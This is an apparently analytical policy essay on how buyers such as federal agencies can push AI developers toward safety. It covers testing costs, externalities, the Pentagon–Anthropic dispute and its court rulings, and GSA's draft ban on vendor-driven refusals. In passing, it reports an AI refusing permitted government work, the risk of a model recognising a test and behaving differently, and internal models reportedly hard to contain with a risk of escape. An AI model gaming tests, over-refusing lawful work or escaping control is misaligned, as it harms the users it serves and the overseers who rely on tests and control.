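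Under this approach, a developer could follow every required practice and still release a model that leaks. Requirements about practices can also be vague. *NIST's Software Un-Standards* (Choi, 2025) argues that NIST's recent frameworks avoid concrete measures and rely on voluntary participation because the agency's attempts to set federal software standards in the 1970s and 1980s failed. A buyer could require good development practices and also run a short automated test on each new version.

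Buyers control enforcement more directly than the other factors. If 20 agencies bought the same assistant for similar work and shared the 152-hour letter test, each would contribute less than eight hours. GSA is building a shared repository of accessibility conformance reports, which should reduce duplicated work. But for AI, a repository of independent test results would be more useful than one of vendors' claims.

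Shared testing could also help private buyers, much as city contracts helped green developers. Few hospitals can assess a frontier model themselves, and a testing laboratory has little reason to train specialists before it has customers. If agencies guaranteed several years of testing work, laboratories could hire those specialists and then serve hospitals and banks too. The developer might still keep its safest version for the government, but a hospital could find out how its own version compared.

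## When the buyer's interests differ from public safety

A bank or hospital will pay for tests that protect its own business, but it has little financial reason to test for dangers that fall mostly on strangers. Economists call such harm an externality because the people who suffer it take no part in the sale.

Suppose a safeguard costs K a year and reduces the yearly chance of a disaster by r. If H is the cost of the disaster, the public gains from the safeguard when

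r × H > K

The buyer gains only when

s × r × H > K

where s is the share of the disaster's cost that the buyer would bear. For example, a safeguard that costs $1 million and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by 1 in 10,000 prevents $10 million of expected harm a year. A hospital group that would bear 1% of the cost saves only $100,000, so it won't pay for the safeguard. Twenty such groups could split the bill and each come out $50,000 ahead, but each would do even better by letting the others pay.

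A government agency should care more about the public than a hospital group does, but it also has its own budget and mission. If the benefits agency's assistant reveals a woman's address to her violent former husband, he could kill her, while the agency might face a lawsuit and bad publicity. The agency could set a limit on leaks that suits its budget but that claimants would reject.

Some buyers want the abilities that worry other people. A military hacking unit needs a model that is good at breaking into networks, and it may count a refusal as a defect. A model that refuses 99% of requests for help with hacking could rank first in a hospital's test and last in the unit's, even if both tests are accurate.

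### Anthropic's two limits

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the clearest case of a large buyer using its purchasing power to remove a developer's restrictions. The best account of how it began is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could choose a target and launch a strike by itself. These limits were purely contractual, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how the military used the model.

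In fall 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

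A published test might have narrowed the disagreement over weapons. If both sides had accepted a limit of one wrongly identified target in 1,000, 2,995 realistic, independent trials without an error would have shown with 95% confidence that the model met it. But no accuracy test could have settled the disagreement over surveillance, because a model that tracked Americans more accurately would have strengthened Anthropic's objection.

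On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language in every Pentagon contract for AI services. He met Amodei on February 24, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns, and he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. If it refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

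Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He signed the formal designation on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the negotiations, emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here."

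### The argument over control

The government's case begins with who should decide how the country fights. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which supported the Pentagon in court, argues that a company may criticize the government or decline its business but can't expect to become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can't replace Amodei as they can a president who misuses a weapon. If every supplier wrote its own rules of war, commanders would have trouble knowing which equipment they could rely on.

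The Pentagon also had practical worries. Michael said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told officials they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander under attack might not have time for that. An Anthropic executive had also asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation, which Michael took as a sign that the company might interfere. Before the ban, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

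The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) adds that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. One of those users was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model in 2025. According to the California court, Anthropic worked promptly to fix that problem, and nothing in the record suggests the agency was unhappy with the result.

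Anthropic said it had never objected to a particular military operation and had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. The government didn't rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company couldn't access, alter or shut down a model once the military had deployed it. A deployed model doesn't change by itself, and Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it rather than update it like ordinary software.

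The Pentagon and cloud companies test each new version before approving it. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with baselines and with people's answers. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests. The California court noted that the government never explained in its record why the tests would fail to reveal hidden biases.

Testing addresses much, but not all, of the worry about tampering, because a model might recognize a test or fail in a situation nobody thought to try. At a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. This reasonable concern applies to every frontier model. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model,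 which left only its claim that it couldn't trust Anthropic.

The California court acknowledged that the Pentagon was entitled to choose another supplier. Buyers who want to make AI safer need the same freedom to set terms and walk away from companies that reject them. It is harder to decide whether a buyer can also punish such a company by interfering with that company's dealings with everyone else.

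### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had acted under two purchasing laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. The courts reached opposite results.

| | Northern District of California, August 27, 2026 | D.C. Circuit, September 25, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, for defense purchases | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose a supply-chain risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
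| Why the court thought the government acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential |
| Ruling | For Anthropic on nearly all claims | For the Pentagon, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a proper chance to respond beforehand. The government's entire written justification was a four-page memo citing Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also thought the government hadn't behaved as if it feared sabotage. It had considered compelling Anthropic to supply Claude, kept negotiating after the designation, and later discussed working with the company on its Mythos model. Hegseth's ban on outside dealings with Anthropic went beyond what Section 3252 allowed.

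The D.C. Circuit majority read the 2018 law much more broadly. The law covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product's design so as to "deny" its function. According to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that backed Anthropic in the case, the majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully controlling something and "deny" to mean declining to allow it, neither requiring a bad motive. The majority also rejected Anthropic's argument that it can't alter deployed models, reasoning that the company shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

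Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the law at deceptive sabotage, not at a contractor that openly enforces limits on how customers use its product. She warned that the company replacing Anthropic would face a choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a ...".

The majority's reading could discourage the behavior that a safety test is supposed to reward. Under that reading, a developer that trains its model to refuse requests for help with biological weapons has designed it to deny a function. An official couldn't exclude the developer on that basis alone, because the law also requires a written finding that exclusion is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available. Still, a developer might decide that it is less likely to be excluded if it offers the Pentagon a model with fewer restrictions.

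The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of Section 3252, which uses narrower language, but the two courts disagree about why the government acted. In the spring, the California court temporarily blocked the government's actions and the D.C. Circuit declined to do so, WFMD reported. In its April order, the D.C. Circuit weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military purchasing during an active conflict.

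Dozens of outside groups and individuals filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, including the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation and employees of OpenAI and Google, according to Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On October 13 the company asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the designation under the 2018 law stands.

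Anthropic kept its two limits, but Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that other developers accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful use" standard. So a large buyer can influence what frontier developers agree to, although here it was pushing for fewer restrictions.

### Refusals, "woke AI" and loyalty

The first draft of GSA's AI clause, published in March 2026, would have extended a similar demand to civilian agencies. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government a license to use a vendor's AI for "any lawful Government purpose". It also said the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's discretionary policies.

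Suppose an employee of the benefits agency asks the assistant to list claimants who have attended political protests. If the agency had a lawful purpose, the draft would have barred the assistant from refusing just because its vendor prohibits political profiling. The claimants have the most to lose, but they would have had no say in the contract.

GSA had a fair reason for wanting such a term. An agency shouldn't discover during an emergency that a vendor's policy prevents its staff from doing lawful work. But the draft didn't distinguish between needless refusals and those that protect the public, and "lawful" is a weak standard where the law lags behind the technology.

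Under the draft, the ban also didn't require vendors to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A vendor could have complied in part by removing a filter outside the model or changing its terms of use. If the model had learned in training to refuse certain requests, the vendor and the agency could have argued about whether those refusals broke the contract.

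The ban was part of the license that GSA removed in June. Will's account of the final clause doesn't mention a replacement, so the ban is probably gone. An agency can still suspend a model at any time, including for refusing too many requests.

The same draft implemented President Trump's July 2025 executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Its two main principles were that a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty, and that it must be a "neutral, nonpartisan tool" that does not favor "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion".

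Most buyers would want the first principle. Taxpayers also have good reason to object to a government chatbot that campaigns for a party, but the second principle is harder to test fairly because people disagree about which views are dogmas. A later administration could keep the contract language and name a different dogma.

GSA removed most of this language from the final clause, including the ban on building "partisan or ideological judgments" into a model. But the government kept the right to test for "unsolicited ideological content", so officials can still look for views they dislike.

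National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), from June 2026, is about ending contracts with companies that act against the administration's AI policies. It applies to the company that makes a model, not only the model. Tillipman points out that it covers contracts under which the company is only a subcontractor. A developer could therefore lose its place in another firm's software even if it has no direct contract with the government.

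This could be useful if the policies concerned safety. A developer that repeatedly hid dangerous test results should lose sensitive work, even if the model it was selling passed. But a rule about "conduct" gives officials more discretion than a rule about a test score, and the Anthropic dispute suggests how they might use it. Tillipman calls governing AI through individual contracts "weak at constraining what the government does with these tools", though very effective at making suppliers comply.

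### Models that nobody buys

A purchase test also can't cover a model that its developer never sells. Axios (November 2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, reported that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. It said that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests, that many employees no longer believed the companies could release their strongest models safely, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

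The developer's staff can give an unreleased model access to the company's code and computers, and have it help build the next model. Spies could steal the model. If it escaped the developer's control, it could harm people who had never been customers. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The company said it might slow down or hold back, while OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

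Strict purchase tests might widen the gap between internal and public models. If a test delays a sale by three months, the developer's employees can use the model during that time. The developer loses revenue during the delay, so it has a reason to fix whatever made the model fail. But if it expects the model to fail, or values it mainly for research, it can skip the test and keep using the model internally.

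A buyer could try to cover internal models by setting conditions for the whole company. A bank's contract might require the developer to test every model above a certain level of ability, including those it doesn't sell, and let an outside laboratory check the results. The Pentagon's cybersecurity program works somewhat like this, since it certifies the contractor and not just the product. But a bank would bear only a small share of the harm from an internal model, and the developer would probably demand a high price for showing outsiders its most valuable secrets.

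Government access to unreleased models depends largely on developers' cooperation, as with CAISI's voluntary agreements. According to the California court, Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before making Mythos available outside the company in April 2026. Officials can learn a lot this way, but they can't withhold a purchase if the developer never offers the model for sale.

### Who should set the criteria

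Congress could make agencies consider harm to outsiders by prohibiting them from buying any frontier model that hasn't passed a specified test for, say, help with biological weapons. The benefits agency would then have to consider a danger that hardly affects its own budget. Congress could also require testing of models that developers use only internally, which purchasing rules can't do by themselves. Or it could make developers pay for more of the harm their models cause, which would give them their own reason to prevent it.

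A law is harder to change than a contract term, but broad wording can leave officials a lot of freedom. For example, two judges and a dissenter couldn't agree on whether the 2018 supply-chain law applied to a company that was open about its restrictions. A safety law should specify what the test measures, who runs it and what result blocks a purchase. It should also give a rejected company a prompt hearing. Anthropic waited six months after the ban for a final ruling in California, and a small developer would have much less money for lawyers.

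An independent standards body could prevent any one buyer from controlling the test. Tillipman proposes that CAISI publish a common method, that accredited outside assessors do the testing, and that the National Security Agency supply details about threats in a confidential annex. A hospital could then use the same evidence as the Pentagon. But CAISI is part of the executive branch, and the White House has already removed one of its leaders, so it would need much stronger legal protection to be independent.

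The testing body could avoid some disputes by measuring models without deciding which limits every buyer should set. It might report how often a model helps with a cyberattack, how often it refuses legitimate security work and how often it misidentifies a military target. A hospital and a military unit could then set different limits using the same results. For dangers that threaten everyone, such as biological weapons, Congress would still need to set a minimum, because otherwise each buyer could choose the limit that suited it best.

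Having several buyers with different aims also helps a developer refuse any one buyer's terms. Anthropic's private customers, who provide most of its revenue, probably made it easier to refuse the Pentagon's. A developer can also offer separate versions, giving the military a model with fewer refusals while leaving a hospital's safeguards in place.

This protection works only if each buyer controls only its own purchases. Hegseth's February announcement would have made any company that wanted military work choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. A bank with a Pentagon contract would have had to drop Claude, however well the model did in the bank's tests. The California court found this boycott illegal, but even without it, having more buyers wouldn't solve the problem of harm to outsiders. Hospitals and banks may disagree about price, privacy and refusals and still all have the same weak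 incentive to pay for tests of how a model could harm others.
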